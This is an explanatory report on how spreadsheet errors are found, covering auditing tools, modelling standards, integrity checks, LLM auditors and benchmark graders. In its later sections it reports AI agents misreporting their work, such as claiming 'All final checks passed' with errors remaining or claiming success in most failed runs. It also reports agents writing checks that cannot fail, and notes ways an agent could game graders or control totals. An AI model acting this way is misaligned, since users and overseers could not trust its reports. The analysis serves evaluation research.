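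*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* compares error-checking software to a spell checker, which catches a typing error that turns "then" into "theb" but not one that turns it into "them". Similarly, the software can miss a wrong formula that would be valid for a different calculation.

### Finding the odd one out

In the sales workbook, January's revenue is =B2*C2 and February's is =B3*C3. Both formulas multiply the cell two columns to the left by the cell one column to the left. Excel can display them in this relative form, as =RC[-2]*RC[-1], which makes all twelve revenue formulas look identical.

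Suppose June's formula, in D7, is =B7*C6, which uses May's price. In relative form it becomes =RC[-2]*R[-1]C[-1], which a program can easily pick out from the other eleven months' formulas. The program compares formulas, not results, so it can find the error even while both prices are $10 and June's revenue is correct.

AmCheck, a research tool from 2014, checks rows or columns of neighbouring cells that seem to do the same calculation. It flags a group if one cell has a different formula from the rest, or a plain number where the others have formulas. It then looks for a formula that fits the whole group and suggests it as a repair. CACheck, a later tool, develops the same approach.

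Another tool, CUSTODES, groups cells that seem to belong together and flags any that don't fit their group. *On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information* (2018) explains that the strongest evidence that cells belong together is that their formulas are copies of each other or depend on other cells in the same pattern. Position, labels and formatting are weaker evidence.

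All these methods assume that most of the formulas in a group are right.

### Smells and units

Programmers use the word "smell" for a feature of a program that often accompanies errors but isn't necessarily an error itself. Felienne Hermans and her colleagues adapted the idea to spreadsheets. The smells they look for include formulas with many operations, references or nested conditions, and long chains of calculations. They also look for worksheets that depend heavily on each other, because a change to one can affect the other.

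A constant inside a formula is another warning sign. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) describes a sum in a financial workbook with "+1000" on the end. Somebody may have added it to force the total to match another figure, or it may be a legitimate adjustment, and only the person who built the workbook could say which.

A tool that flags every smell can produce many false alarms. When Barowy and colleagues ran one called FaultySheet Detective on a workbook without errors, it flagged 15 of the 19 formulas.

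Unit inference uses the row and column headings to work out what kind of quantity each cell holds. UCheck, a tool by Robin Abraham and Martin Erwig, does this and then looks for formulas that combine incompatible quantities. If June's formula were =B7+C7, for example, it would add 100 units to a price of $10 and get 110, which makes no sense as revenue. But a unit check wouldn't catch =B7*C6, which multiplies June's units by May's price, because the units and price are still the right kinds of quantity. It also wouldn't catch a total that leaves out December, since everything in the total is revenue.

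### How ExceLint finds breaks in the layout

ExceLint, an add-in for Excel, relies on the fact that people usually arrange formulas in rectangular blocks. It works in five steps:

1. It turns each reference into an arrow from the formula to the cell it uses. In D2, =B2*C2 has one arrow that goes two columns to the left, written (−2, 0), and another that goes one column to the left, (−1, 0).
2. It adds up the arrows to get a "fingerprint" for the formula, in this case (−3, 0). All twelve revenue formulas have the same fingerprint.
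3. It divides the sheet into rectangles of cells that share a fingerprint.
4. It tries replacing the fingerprint of some formulas with that of a neighbouring rectangle, and calculates whether the layout would become simpler.
5. It ranks these possible corrections and shows the best ones. By default, they cover at most 5% of the sheet.

ExceLint measures how simple the layout is with a quantity called normalised entropy. If *n* is the number of cells and *p*ᵢ is the share of them in rectangle *i*, the entropy is:

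−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*

It is zero when all the cells are in one rectangle and rises as the sheet breaks up into more pieces.

ExceLint catches the error when June's formula is =B7*C6, which has the fingerprint (−3, −1). The revenue column then splits into three rectangles, with five cells above June, June itself and six cells below. The entropy of that column alone is 0.37, and correcting June's formula reduces it to zero. ExceLint would rank this correction highly because it moves one reference by one row and makes the cell match a larger block. It ranks corrections lower if they would change large parts of a sheet, because two blocks that differ greatly are usually meant to do different calculations.

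If the total in D14 is =SUM(D2:D12), which leaves out D13, ExceLint does not flag it. The program compares totals only with neighbouring totals, and D14 has none. Comparing a total with the cells above it would raise a false alarm in almost every workbook, because they always differ. If the company added a cost column with =SUM(E2:E13) in E14, the two totals would have different fingerprints, (0, −77) and (0, −78), and ExceLint could flag the mismatch.

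The fingerprint also leaves out what a formula does with the cells it uses. The formulas =B7+C7 and =B7*C7 have the same fingerprint, so ExceLint would miss the error in June's revenue of $110, although comparing the full formulas would catch it.

### How many errors ExceLint finds

Barowy and colleagues tested ExceLint and CUSTODES on 70 workbooks from a public collection that many researchers use. The workbooks had 360 formulas on average. The researchers spent about 34 hours checking the formulas by hand to find out which were wrong.

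| Tool | Errors correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ExceLint | 89 | 223 |
| CUSTODES | 52 | 1,816 |

ExceLint raised 312 flags across 70 workbooks, and 89 of them, about three in ten, were real errors, compared with three in a hundred for CUSTODES. ExceLint took a median of five seconds per workbook, so checking its flags is little work for the number of errors found.

The comparison is harsh on CUSTODES, however, because Barowy and colleagues counted a cell as an error only if its formula was clearly wrong. They found that CUSTODES mostly detects typed numbers where a formula should be, and they didn't count most of these because the number was usually right. A correct number typed over a formula is still a silent error if anyone is going to change the inputs, so some of the 1,816 false alarms were probably useful. ExceLint would miss such cells because it only compares formulas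 with other formulas. CUSTODES's developers had used a broader definition of an error and reported that 62% of its flags were correct on the same workbooks.

ExceLint found 62% of the known errors in the average workbook. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is probably too high. They searched for errors using ExceLint's own coloured map of the workbook, so they were most likely to find errors that disturb its pattern. They also report that every flag in the median workbook was a real error, but they scored a workbook as 100% when ExceLint flagged nothing. This happened in 33 of the 70 workbooks, and 11 of those contained errors.

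ExceLint also found the famous error in Reinhart and Rogoff's workbook. One row had four formulas that counted observations for all 20 countries, followed by 16 formulas that left out five of them. ExceLint marked the four correct formulas as the error because they were the smaller group. Anyone who looked at both groups would easily see which one was wrong, but an agent that applied the suggested correction automatically would spread the error to the whole row.

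### Panko's comparison of people and software

Aurigemma and Panko ran a much harder test of two tools, Excel's built-in error check and the commercial program Spreadsheet Professional. They used the 44 student workbooks in which people working without software had found 54 of the 97 errors.

Five students who had nearly finished a course on spreadsheet development ran both tools on every workbook. They already knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether the tool had flagged each one in a way that would help a reviewer. The researchers told them to give the tool the benefit of the doubt.

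With 97 errors, two tools and five students, there were 970 chances to record a useful flag. Only five useful flags (0.5%) were recorded, all by the same student.

The 0.5% figure includes each error ten times, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56% that people found. A fairer comparison would treat an error as found if any student thought either tool had usefully flagged it. Even then, the tools found at most five of the 97 errors, or about 5%.

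Planning errors, in which the student had the wrong calculation in mind, made up 84% of the total. These errors often leave nothing unusual in the file. But the tools also did badly on the 16 execution errors, producing three useful flags out of 160 chances.

Earlier tests with planted errors had gone much better for software. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a real company's workbook, and the two best tools found 84% and 80% of them. Anderson also ran 11 tools on the 15 errors he had planted for his 2004 study. They found 27% on average, compared with 37% for the people, but the two were good at different things:

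| Planted error | People | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Problem with the year 2000 | 2% | 36% |
| Formula with an incomplete range | 52% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Sum that includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| Formula that leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |

The tools did best on numbers stored as text, which a program can identify with certainty but a person can hardly see. This is a good reason to use both software and human review. Aurigemma and Panko argue that researchers often plant the kinds of errors the tools were designed to find, which would explain why the tools scored much better on planted errors than on natural ones.

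In contrast, software helped the auditors find most of the errors identified in Powell and colleagues' audit of 50 company workbooks. Maps of the workbook's structure revealed 43% of them, Spreadsheet Professional's tests 35% and another tool 2%. The auditors found only 18% by reading the remaining formulas. But they ran the tools first, so errors that a person might have found anyway were attributed to the software. The percentages also exclude errors that nobody found, so they would overstate the software's share if the auditors missed most of the planning errors, as Aurigemma and Panko suspect.

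Part of the disagreement may come from the workbooks. A company's workbook often has hundreds of copied formulas, so one that breaks the pattern stands out. The students built a two-year income statement with few repeated formulas, which left the software little to compare. Aurigemma and Panko also tested only the flags, not the maps, which were the most productive method in the company audit.

Later tools address some of these objections. ExceLint has far fewer false alarms than CUSTODES, includes a map, and was tested on errors people had really made. But it doesn't solve the problem of planning errors. If a student misunderstands how to calculate wages and uses the same wrong formula for both years, the formulas match, so ExceLint doesn't flag them. Nobody seems to have run it on the 44 student workbooks, but it would probably miss most of the planning errors there too.

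### Language models as auditors

A language model can read labels, notes and instructions as well as formulas, so it may find errors that leave the structure intact. For example, it could detect that the formula in a cell labelled "Revenue after refunds" doesn't subtract any refunds.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* includes 100 tasks in which an agent has to find and repair errors that finance professionals planted in complete workbooks. The workbooks average 21 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, fully repaired 12% of the workbooks and got 50% of the target cells right. GPT-5.2 fully repaired 8% and got 39% of the cells right.

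The results vary a lot by type of error:

| Type of error | Opus 4.6, target cells right | GPT-5.2, target cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 87% | 20% |
| Wrong lookup | 58% | 48% |
| Relative and absolute references confused | 57% | 32% |
| Inconsistent colour coding | 49% | 62% |
| Mismatched units | 45% | 32% |
| Wrong reference to another sheet | 44% | 44% |
| Value counted twice | 40% | 57% |
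| Number typed into a formula | 40% | 31% |
| Average over the wrong range | 27% | 38% |
| Visible error value, such as #REF! | 18% | 22% |

With 100 tasks and ten types of error, each figure is probably based on a small number of workbooks, so the exact ranking means little. It is still surprising that visible errors rank last, since a #REF! is easy to see. The reason may be that the score measures repair, and an agent that fails to restore one broken link leaves every cell that depends on it wrong.

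For the same reason, the scores aren't detection rates. In a financial model of the car-repair chain Monro, Opus 4.6 found all three places where the workbook counted a value twice but corrected only two. In the third, two balance sheet lines took their figures from the same cells. Opus 4.6 treated this as one of several doubtful cases and left it unchanged, so one cell showed 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14.

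An agent can also add errors while it looks for them. In another workbook, the task was to correct font colours that didn't match the type of cell. Opus 4.6 started changing formulas instead, and turned a value of −0.3 into 0.3 when it only had to make the number blue. An unnecessary change like this fails the task, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many tasks failed for that reason. Models newer than the eight in the paper may well do better.

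*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested 20 models on smaller problems. One was a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, several models found 9 to 11, and GPT-4o mini found only two. The stronger models were good at finding wrong references in formulas, but many models missed a price of 50 that should have been 500 and the misspelling "Decemeber", which an ordinary spell checker would have caught.

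The models did much worse on a workbook that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. Its formulas used names such as "shortest side" instead of cell addresses, and four of them contained an error. A model scored one point for detecting each error and one for fixing it. The best score was three out of eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got one. No model noticed the two formulas that returned the wrong side. Thorne called the models' ability to spot errors "very variable" in ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025). Each model had only one attempt, and the models are now old.

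Thorne doesn't report false alarms, and a detection rate can be meaningless without them. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether models could detect errors in financial statements. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 detectable errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 correct statements. But in seven of the 14 test runs, the model flagged every statement as having an error. Those runs also found 100% of the errors, yet they would be useless to an accountant. The false alarms usually came from misinterpreting a real difference between figures. For instance, the visible lines in a simplified statement may not add up to the total because the statement omits some lines.

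The wording of the request also affects what a model reports. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models proofread short texts, and some prompts gave the number of errors. When GPT-5.4 received the correct number, its score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Someone who asks a model to "find the five errors" in a workbook may therefore get five items whether or not they are the right ones.

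### How well the tools fit agents' errors

There is a good case for running these tools on everything an agent builds, because they are fast and agents make errors that software can find. Finance experts who reviewed workbooks by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 for *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that both agents often replaced formulas with fixed values. A separate tool also doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes an agent whose own script reported "All final checks passed!" while the workbook still contained 14 Excel errors, which any program that searches for error values would have found.

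Agents often write formulas with a short program that fills a whole column, which can make mistakes harder for error-checking software to find. A person who types a formula twelve times may get one wrong, but a mistake in the agent's program will usually appear in all twelve, so the column will look consistent.

Going by how the methods work, they would flag these errors in the sales workbook:

| Error | ExceLint | Comparing each cell with its neighbours, including typed numbers | Searching for constants in formulas |
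|---|---|---|---|
| June uses May's price | Yes | Yes | No |
| June's revenue typed as 1000 | No | Yes | No |
| All twelve revenues typed | No | No | No |
| Price typed into every formula, as in =B2*10 | No | No | Yes |
| Total stops at D12 | No | No | No |
| 5% discount missing from every month | No | No | No |
| Refunds left out | No | No | No |

A single revenue typed as a number stands out in a column of formulas, but if all twelve are typed, the column looks like ordinary input data.

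A program can even flag the correct formulas instead of the wrong ones. For example, the agent that inserted a row for a trade fair above June did not update the formulas, so the seven from June to December now use the row above their own. The other six, for the trade fair and the five earlier months, are correct. A coloured map would show the break clearly, but a tool that treats the smaller group as wrong would flag the six correct formulas.

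Misreadings of the task are the biggest gap in what this software can detect. Along with poor judgement, they caused most of the failures of the stronger agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested, and a workbook that answers the wrong question can still have consistent formulas and units. Invented inputs are just as hard to find, because a program that examines only the workbook's structure can't distinguish a made-up price from a real one.

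Consistent formulas make a reviewer's job easier. If a program confirms that all twelve revenue formulas are the same, the reviewer has to read only one and compare it with the instructions. In a simulation with a thousand rows, this could reduce the number of formulas to read from thousands to a few dozen. The reviewer may still miss an error, but can spend much more time on each distinct formula.

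A second model can also calculate the important figures from the instructions, without seeing the workbook. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test on medical physics calculations, gives some support for this. GPT-6 Luna detected 98.6% of 143 planted errors when it received only the reported result, but 89.5% when it received the full worksheet. One plausible explanation is that the model had to do its own calculation when it had only the result, and tended to follow the worksheet's reasoning when it had the worksheet.

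These were short calculations, and nobody has shown that the same approach works for a large financial model. GPT-6 Luna missed 11 of the 44 errors in which the calculation left out a factor, but only three of the 58 other formula errors. It detected 93% of the errors that changed the result by more than 20% and 64% of those that changed it by less than 5%, though only 22 of the planted errors were that small.

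## Modelling standards and checks built into the workbook

Comparing files, reviewing formulas and running error-finding software all happen after the workbook is built. The builder can also lay out the workbook so that errors are harder to make and easier to see, and add formulas that test the results at every recalculation.

Some organisations publish rules for doing this. *The FAST Standard* (FAST Standard Organisation, 2019) is a detailed rule book for financial models. ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) is a shorter set of principles that ICAEW drew up after comparing seven organisations' standards. The UK government's *SCM Technical Build Guidance* (2021) has many of the same rules.

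### What the rules guard against

Under both FAST and the ICAEW code, inputs should be kept apart from calculations, and each input should be entered in only one place. The sales workbook breaks the second rule by repeating its price in twelve cells, so somebody can update the price for some months and miss others.

FAST also puts time periods in columns, so each item has its own row, with one formula that the builder copies across the months. A June formula that uses May's price would break the row's pattern.

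Neither standard lets a builder type a price or a tax rate into a formula, where it won't update when the input changes. Some constants are allowed, depending on what they mean. ICAEW accepts 24 in a formula when it means hours in a day, but not when it means a number of staff, which could change. It wants a labelled cell for 3.28084, the number of feet in a metre, because many readers wouldn't recognise it.

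Formulas should also be short. Under FAST, a formula should be no longer than the reader's thumb and take no more than 24 seconds to explain. ICAEW treats such limits as rough guides because some calculations are easier to follow in a single formula. Long formulas make it hard to find errors and to confirm that a correct workbook is correct. Poeltl and colleagues describe a Hard task that Fable 5.1 answered correctly with nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells, which would be very hard to review.

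Stating units helps prevent errors of scale. If a company sells 5 thousand tonnes at $200 a tonne, a formula that multiplies 5 by 200 gives $1,000 instead of $1 million. A "thousand tonnes" label helps the reader notice the mistake.

Workbooks need a rule for signs because some builders store costs as negative numbers and others don't. Suppose the sales company has revenue of $12,000 and costs of $9,000. If the costs cell holds −9,000 and the profit formula subtracts it, profit comes to $21,000 instead of $3,000.

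### Where the standards disagree

The standards agree that a workbook needs a sign convention but differ on which one. In FAST, costs are positive on the calculation sheets and negative on the sheets that present results. ICAEW accepts either convention but recommends using the same one throughout. Under FAST, a builder has to change the sign of costs between sheets and can forget to do so. To make the change easy to see, FAST requires writing it as "-1 *" instead of a lone minus sign.

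They also disagree about named ranges. A builder can name the cell that holds the price, so that =B2*$F$1 becomes =B2*UnitPrice. The second formula is easier to read, and the name normally still refers to the same cell when somebody copies the formula, which prevents the error caused by missing dollar signs.

FAST nevertheless bans names in most formulas because a name doesn't show which cell it points to. If UnitPrice points to an old price of $9, all twelve months will be wrong, even though every formula looks correct. Copying a sheet can also leave a workbook with two identical names that point to different cells. ICAEW's *Intro to financial modelling part 11* also argues that names can make files large and slow.

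ICAEW's code accepts formulas with or without names, as long as any names are clear. The modelling firm Operis has its own method based on named ranges. Operis's *To Name or Not to Name?* advises beginners to follow one framework consistently, whether that is FAST, the firm's own method or another.

A reasonable compromise is to name only a few inputs that the whole model uses, such as the tax rate, so that a reviewer can quickly check where each name points. Poeltl and colleagues gave this rule to every agent in MBABench-2.0. In Thorne's tests, language models did badly at finding errors in a workbook with named cells. This is only weak support for using fewer names, because the workbook also differed in other ways that may explain the result.

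### Do standards reduce errors?

The case for these standards rests mainly on experience. The FAST Standard Organisation says its rules came from practitioners who had seen "good ideas" fail, and ICAEW says good practice should make errors less likely. Neither compares error rates in models built with and without its rules.

Some of the rules very probably help prevent particular errors. For example, if a price is stored in only one cell, somebody updating it can't forget to change it for one of the months. It is less clear how much a whole standard reduces errors, because its rules may do little when the task itself was misunderstood.

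MBABench-2.0 gave each agent a set of "house standards", like those a firm gives its staff, with rules on layout, formulas, signs and checks. Agents usually built well-structured workbooks even for the hardest tasks, but their answers were wrong more often as the tasks got harder. A well-structured workbook can therefore still contain wrong numbers. No agent worked without the standards, so the results don't show whether the standards prevented any errors.

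### Three integrity checks

An integrity check is a formula in the workbook that tests whether a required relation holds. If B10 and B20 should be equal, the check could be =IF(ABS(B10-B20)<0.01,"OK","FAIL"). ABS ignores the sign of the difference, and the tolerance of 0.01 stops tiny rounding differences from causing a false alarm.

Suppose the sales company starts the year with $2,000 in cash, a $1,000 loan and $1,000 of equity (the owners' share). It sells goods for $12,000 and spends $9,000, all in cash. It ends the year with $5,000 in cash, the same loan and $4,000 of equity.

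**Balance sheet.** Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and here $5,000 = $1,000 + $4,000. If the cash calculation leaves out $100 of costs but the profit calculation includes them, cash comes to $5,100 and the check fails. But if the revenue total leaves out December, cash and equity are both $1,000 too low, so the check still passes, with $4,000 on each side.

**Cash reconciliation.** Opening cash plus receipts minus payments must equal closing cash. Models usually check this by comparing the cash flow statement with the balance sheet. If the cash figure on the balance sheet is just a link to the cash flow statement, the check compares a number with itself. For a past year, the bank statement is a better comparison. It shows $5,000, while the model shows only $4,000 because December is missing, so the comparison would reveal the error.

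Even a comparison with the bank can miss two errors that cancel. Suppose the agent leaves out a $400 sale and a $400 bill. Closing cash is $2,000 + $11,600 − $8,600 = $5,000, which matches the bank statement. Profit is also right, but revenue and costs are both $400 too low.

A workbook can check a total by calculating it in two ways. If the company sells in two regions, the twelve monthly totals should add up to the same revenue as the two regional totals. If the monthly sum leaves out December, it gives $11,000 while the regional sum gives $12,000, which reveals the error. The check misses errors that affect both sums equally. If every price is $9 instead of $10, both sums give $10,800. They can also share a range error, for example if the agent's program uses the same wrong last row for every total.

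Here is how the three checks would respond to four errors:

| Error | Balance sheet | Cash against the bank | Months against regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of costs missing from the cash calculation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Monthly total leaves out December | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Every price entered as $9 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A $400 sale and a $400 bill both left out | Passes | Passes | Passes |

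A comparison with the number of invoices would catch the last error.

A rule that prevents one error can make a check useless. If three regions share a budget, ICAEW recommends calculating the last share from the others, so that the shares always add up to 100%. If the shares should be 50%, 30% and 20% but somebody types 60% for the first, the last share drops to 10%, and a check that the total is 100% still passes.

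Workbooks can also include warnings about things that aren't errors. FM magazine's *Excel modelling* recommends a warning that appears when the results don't come from the base case, so that nobody accidentally uses the "Best Case" to make a decision.

### Checks against an outside source

The bank statement is useful because it comes from outside the workbook. An internal consistency check can show that two figures in the workbook disagree, but not that either is right. Comparing a figure with an outside source can reveal an error that affects the whole model.

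A forecast can't be checked against a bank statement, so the builder has to compare it with something less exact, such as the profit margins of similar companies. The sales company's margin is $3,000 / $12,000, or 25%. If revenue leaves out December, the margin falls to about 18%. A check that accepts anything between 10% and 30% would accept both margins, but it would catch a profit of $21,000.

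The house standards in MBABench-2.0 called for agents to compare their main results with outside benchmarks or similar companies. Most agents added a section called "Sense Checks", but it nearly always tested the spreadsheet model against itself. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra's "same-sample benchmark" was another forecast made from the same inputs.

Fable 5.1 was the most likely to use outside benchmarks when it ran in Claude Code or Claude Cowork. In one task, it compared interest, debt payments and cash with stated ranges. But it sometimes derived the ranges from the workbook's own inputs.

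### Checks that cannot fail

In one task, GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, set each forecast to the average of the past five years' values. It then checked that each forecast fell within the range of those five values, which an average always does.

Suppose revenue in the past five years was $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000. The average is $10,000, which passes a check that it lies between the lowest and highest figures. If somebody types the last figure as $120,000, the average rises to $31,600. The check still passes, because the highest figure has risen too. It would catch a formula that added up the five figures without dividing by five, but it can't show whether the past figures are right or whether their average is a sensible forecast.

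The same problem can affect the master flag, a cell that summarises all the checks. FAST and ICAEW both recommend keeping it in view as the user scrolls. In a task called Momentum, Grok 4.6, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote this flag:

=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")

The master flag's formula counts the cells that contain "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. But a broken check may return #VALUE!, which COUNTIF doesn't count as "FAIL". The master flag then shows "OK" even though nobody knows whether that check would have passed. Poeltl and colleagues found this problem in dozens of workbooks from several agents.

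If each of the 24 cells from D7 to D30 holds a check, this version fixes the problem:

=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"OK")=ROWS(D7:D30),"OK","FAIL")

ROWS gives the number of rows in the range, which is 24. The original formula needs no cell to say "FAIL", whereas the repaired one needs all 24 to say "OK". The difference matters when a check returns neither:

| The 24 checks | Original flag | Repaired flag |
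|---|---|---|
| All say "OK" | OK | OK |
| One says "FAIL" | FAIL | FAIL |
| One returns #VALUE! | OK | FAIL |
| One is blank | OK | FAIL |

The repaired flag would give a false alarm if its range included a heading or an empty row, so the builder has to keep those out. Both versions will ignore a new check added in D31 unless someone also extends the range. Neither version can detect a check that always passes.

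Other flags failed for simpler reasons. Opus 5, working in Excel, often typed the flag as plain text or gave it a fixed green colour. It wrote "ALL CHECKS PASS" in one summary while the debt calculations contained #NAME? errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave one flag a permanent blue background, so it couldn't turn red.

The easiest way to test a flag is to break a check on purpose in a copy of the workbook. The user can replace one check with =1/0, which returns #DIV/0!, and see whether the flag changes. Individual checks can be tested the same way, by introducing an error that should make them fail. A check is useless if nobody can think of such an error.

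### Why the builder shouldn't write the only checks

A builder who misunderstands the task will probably write checks based on the same misunderstanding. In MBABench-2.0, some agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. A check that compared total wages by month with total wages by employee would still pass, because both totals would be twice the right amount.

This matters more for the stronger agents, since misreadings and poor judgement caused most of their failures. The builder's own checks won't reliably catch either. Someone else should therefore provide at least some of the checks, preferably the person who asked for the work, because they know what they meant. A second agent with the same unclear instructions might misread them in the same way.

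The builder's checks still catch slips, such as a cost that reaches the profit calculation but not the cash calculation, and the agent can then fix them before delivering the file. Building and delivery errors caused nearly half of the weaker agents' failures, so working checks could help those agents a lot. Such errors caused a much smaller share of the stronger agents' failures, but that share counts only the errors that remained at the end. These agents' checks may already have removed many others.

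The builder should write checks, but they aren't enough on their own, because they can all work perfectly in a model built to answer the wrong question.

### What the user can specify beforehand

A user can prepare some checks before the agent starts, when the agent's results can't influence what they expect.

The simplest check is a control total, a figure that the user calculates from the source data and the workbook must match. For the sales workbook, the user could specify 12 months, 1,200 units and revenue of $12,000. A sum that left out December would fail on revenue, and so would a price of $9. But if the agent knows the required total, it can make the workbook match by adding a correction to a formula. The user can prevent this by withholding some control totals until the agent has finished.

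Comparing a model's output with known past results tests its method as well as its data. The user can enter last year's inputs and compare the model's profit with last year's accounts. If the model deducts salaries twice, its profit will be too low. The comparison won't test anything new, such as a discount that starts this year.

Testing a spreadsheet model with extreme inputs shows whether it still works when conditions change. Poeltl and colleagues give examples such as halving revenue or moving the valuation date by a year. In the DayMonthYear task, Fable 5.1 produced the only workbook with every answer right, but even that workbook broke when important inputs changed substantially. Gemini 3.8 Flash built a valuation that returned #DIV/0! when profit before tax fell to zero.

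Changing an input can also reveal errors that an IF formula hides. FAST warns that a formula such as =IF(A1=1,B1,#REF!) shows no error as long as A1 is 1. The error appears only when somebody changes A1, for example to switch to another scenario.

ICAEW recommends deciding how the results should change before changing the inputs, because almost any result can seem reasonable without a prediction.

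## Why automatic graders pass wrong workbooks

Researchers who test agents on hundreds of tasks can't pay an expert to read every workbook, so they use automatic graders. The easiest thing to automate is comparing the agent's numbers with those in a reference workbook. This check misses some faults, as a short argument shows:

1. The grader compares the final values in certain cells with the values in the reference workbook.
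2. Some faults leave all of those values unchanged.
3. If all the compared values match, the grader passes the file.

A workbook with one of these faults therefore passes. In the sales workbook, for example, neither the 12000 typed over the sum nor the price typed into =B2*10 changes any result until somebody changes an input. Whether this argument applies to a particular grader depends on what that grader compares.

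### What graders compare

The *SpreadsheetBench 2* grader mostly compares calculated values. When Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (*RubricCraft*, 2026) ran it on 259 tasks, it compared values in 242, formulas in nine and font colours in eight. In those 242 tasks, an agent could replace every formula in the workbook with its up-to-date result without lowering its score.

The grader also has a 1% tolerance, according to Hasanbeig and colleagues. Graders need some tolerance because correct calculations can round differently, but 1% is enough to hide real errors. For the sales company's discounted revenue of $11,400, a grader with this tolerance would accept anything from $11,286 to $11,514, including the $11,428.57 that comes from wrongly dividing by 1.05.

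MBABench-2.0 is much stricter about numerical accuracy. Poeltl and colleagues accept an answer if it rounds to the right value at the precision the question requires, or if it is off by no more than one part in a million, which is about one cent on $11,400. They are more lenient about presentation and accept a fraction in place of a percentage, a number stored as text, or a cost with the opposite sign, as most people reading the answer would. They never accept thousands in place of millions, and a separate criterion covers numbers stored as text.

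Other graders leave out whole kinds of content. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) created 150 tasks by removing formulas, charts, pivot tables and formatting rules from real workbooks and asking agents to recreate them. Its grader scores only what has changed since the start of the task, which prevents an agent from earning points by returning the file untouched. But the grader scores charts only if the task requires a new one, so an agent asked to write a formula could ruin an existing chart without losing points.

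The same grader checks a pivot table, which summarises a list of data, by comparing the names of its fields. It doesn't directly check whether the table adds up the figures or counts them. Comparing names usually works, because Excel calls a field "Sum of Revenue" or "Count of Revenue" by default. But if an agent renames the field "Revenue", the grader can't distinguish a total of $12,000 from a count of 12 months.

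An agent's own report is much less reliable than any of these graders. Uniyal and colleagues found that when agents scored below 10% on a task, they still claimed success in their final message in 80.7% of runs with Claude models and 43.2% of runs with GPT models. The newest of these models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### Checking more than the final values

A grader can change a workbook's inputs and compare the results again. Ma and colleagues designed the first *SpreadsheetBench* this way, with several versions of each workbook that contain different numbers. A total that an agent typed as a number for one version will be wrong for the next.

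A grader that reruns the agent's program with different inputs can still pass a wrong workbook. If the program adds up the revenues in Python and pastes in the total, the total will be right every time, but every workbook will contain a fixed number instead of a formula. To test the workbook itself, the grader has to change the inputs in the delivered file and recalculate it.

Graders can also check the cells that the agent should have left alone. *SpreadsheetBench 2* does this by requiring every cell to match the reference. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a looser rule that requires all target cells to match but only 99.8% of the other cells to stay the same. In the median task, 6,374 cells should stay the same, so a workbook could pass with 12 of them wrong, which is enough to hold a year of monthly figures.

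The benchmark's paper defines the strict rule. The program that Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote to run the benchmark's comparison uses the 0.2% allowance, so pass rates from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

A third response is to reject hardcoded answers. In MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues reject a hardcoded number even if it is correct, because nobody can verify whether the workbook calculated it or the agent copied it from another program. Only text answers such as "Yes" may be hardcoded. In the DayMonthYear task, one hardcoded answer out of 130 is enough to fail the task.

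A grader that applied this rule only to the answer cell would still miss some typed numbers. If somebody types a number over D14 in the sales workbook, the Summary sheet still contains a formula, =Sales!D14. The grader has to follow that reference to find the typed total.

The table below shows what each check would catch in the sales workbook if a grader used it alone. The new inputs are a price of $11 and 150 units in December.

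| Fault | Summary figure | Value of every cell | Total must be a formula | Summary figure with new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total typed over the sum | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Price typed into the monthly formulas | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Sum stops at D12 while December is still blank | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Note in another cell deleted | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
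| Hidden sheet made visible | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Changing the inputs catches the most faults here, but only because the new inputs include both the price and December's units. Changing March's units alone would miss the second and third faults. Detecting the hidden sheet requires a comparison of sheet settings, like the one that eight of Codex's workbooks failed in Wu and Wu's tests.

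### Language models as graders

Comparing cells can't show whether a label is clear or a formula is easy to follow. To judge these qualities, researchers often have a language model grade each file against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

A rubric can have gaps too. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a column of totals. The rubric requires a column called Total with the right sums and no changes to the other sheets. One agent writes formulas and another pastes the same numbers, and both get full marks because no criterion mentions formulas. The gap is hard to notice until somebody compares the two attempts.

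To measure how often automatic graders pass wrong work, the researchers had three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5) attempt the 259 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded all 777 workbooks from 0 to 4. The researchers called a workbook wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched the reference, and counted a grade of 3.5 or higher as a pass.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a plain rubric for each task from the instructions and the starting workbook. When it graded with these rubrics, it passed 133 of the 312 wrong workbooks (42.6%). With RubricCraft's improved rubrics, it passed 92 (29.5%).

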